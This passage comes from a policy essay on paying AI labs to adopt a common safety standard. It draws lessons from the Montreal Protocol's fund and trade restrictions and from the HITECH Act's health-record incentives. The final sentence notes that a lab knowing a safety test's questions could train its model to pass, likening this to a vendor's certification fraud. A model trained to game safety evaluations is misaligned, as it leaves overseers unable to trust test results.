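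Counting the two free players, both schemes produced about 50 purchases of protection per dollar. Shafran spent 8 or 9 cents a round, which was too little to rule out the bad equilibrium under either scheme. Ranked payments would have needed about 10 cents. With five groups per scheme, the experiment is limited evidence, but it is a reason for caution about relying on a few well-paid adopters to bring in the rest, especially when the benefits are hard to see. Participants reacted more to whether they had just suffered a loss than to what the others had done.

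### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known case of paying reluctant parties to join a common standard. Since 1990, richer members have covered developing countries' extra costs of complying through the Multilateral Fund. This is close to the payment that holds D in place, because the Fund pays only for a country's shortfall.

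The Multilateral Fund's first three-year budget, for 1991–1993, was $160 million, and its second was $510 million, according to the Fund. The budget agreed in 2023 was just under $1 billion, the largest up to then, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. Governments were due to negotiate the 2027–2029 budget in November 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

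Every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty. The campaign group EIA (2025) reports that the 147 developing countries are collectively ahead of the required cuts in HCFCs, a major group of chemicals. EIA complains that the Fund still has plenty of money it could be spending.

The treaty also bars members from trading the controlled chemicals, and some products that contain them, with non-members. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the threat of these restrictions did most to make joining self-enforcing. Once most countries were members, staying out meant losing access to most of the market. The threat was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to stop production from moving to non-members. In Barrett's account, the payments ensured that developing countries would gain by joining, and made it fair to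 threaten them if they didn't.

In the four-lab example, when an outsider gains 12 from each lab that adopts, maintaining full adoption costs the payer 120. If the members impose a restriction that lowers an outsider's payoff by 12 for each member, an outsider no longer gains from the others' restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, and the payer has to cover only the original shortfall of 6 for D, the one remaining holdout.

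A trade restriction of this kind is weak while membership is small, because an outsider can still trade with all the other non-members. To address this, the Montreal Protocol took effect only after ratification by at least eleven countries that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A pledge that binds only if enough labs sign uses the same idea.

This history doesn't show whether the threat mattered more than the money. China and India stayed out of the original treaty and joined in 1991 and 1992, after its members had created the Fund. The threat alone had not brought them in, but the ban on imports from non-members had only just begun. Both the threat and the money were in place when the two countries joined, so their decisions don't show what either would have achieved alone.

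Several things made the ozone problem easier than frontier AI. The treaty has almost 200 members, but a few companies made most of the chemicals, and some of them could sell the replacements. The United States expected to gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply with the first controls, longer than today's chatbots have existed.

Cheating was also easier to detect, because anyone with the right instruments can measure these chemicals in the air, whereas no instrument can detect a secret training run that way. Even with such measurements, scientists did not report until 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China.

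The closest equivalent to the trade restrictions might be refusing to supply advanced chips or computing power to labs that stay outside the standard. This would be weakest against Chinese labs, because the US already restricts chip sales to China for other reasons and so has less left to withhold.

### Electronic health records in the United States

The HITECH Act, part of the US economic stimulus law of February 2009, paid doctors and hospitals to replace paper records with electronic ones. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, or $63,750 through Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Hospital payments started from a base of $2 million, adjusted for each hospital's size and share of Medicare patients. From 2015, Medicare paid less to those who had not complied. The programme spent more than $35 billion in all, about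 six months of Anthropic's current revenue.

Some hospitals, including psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, did not qualify for the payments, so they give a rough idea of what would have happened without the money. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) compared them with eligible hospitals in *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption*.

| Yearly rise in the share of hospitals with electronic records | 2008–2010 | 2011–2015 |
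|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Adoption sped up among both groups, but by about 8 points a year more among the eligible hospitals. This is good evidence that the programme worked, although psychiatric hospitals are not a perfect comparison for general ones. It doesn't separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties, because the 2009 law announced both. A hospital that bought a system in 2013 may have wanted the money, feared the later penalty, or both.

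The programme did much less for coordination. One of its main aims was to let hospitals read the records of patients treated elsewhere. *Progress in Interoperability* (Holmgren, Patel and Adler-Milstein, 2017) reports that only 29.7% of hospitals were finding, sending, receiving and integrating outside records electronically in 2015, up from 24.5% the year before. Fewer than one in five hospitals said they often used outside records when treating patients.

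Most of the money went to hospitals for installing and using their own systems, and the early rules required little exchange of records with others. Sharing records also made it easier for patients to leave for a competitor, and the payments did not cover that loss. Software companies had a similar reason to make their systems hard to connect. In 2016, Congress passed another law that banned unreasonable interference with the exchange of records.

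In the four-lab example, this would be like covering each lab's adoption cost without creating the 10 that it gains from each fellow adopter. The labs would all adopt, but the standard would never become self-sustaining. A payer that wants labs to accept one another's safety tests should therefore pay them when they do. If it pays them for having a testing department, all four labs may set one up and still not accept each other's tests.

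The government had more power over hospitals than it has over AI labs. Medicare is one of a hospital's largest customers, so even a small cut in its rates hurts the hospital's finances. There were also thousands of hospitals, so no single holdout could make the programme fail, and the product they were buying was fairly mature. A standard for frontier AI has only a few possible members, and its tests may be out of date within a year.

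Checking compliance was still difficult. The health department's inspector general estimated in 2017 that about 12% of the Medicare payments it had reviewed went to doctors who had not met the requirements. That year, the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle claims that it had cheated on its certification. The Justice Department alleged that the company had typed the 16 drug codes needed for the test into its software, which was supposed to retrieve any drug code from a full database. An AI lab that knew the questions in a safety test could similarly train its model to pass.
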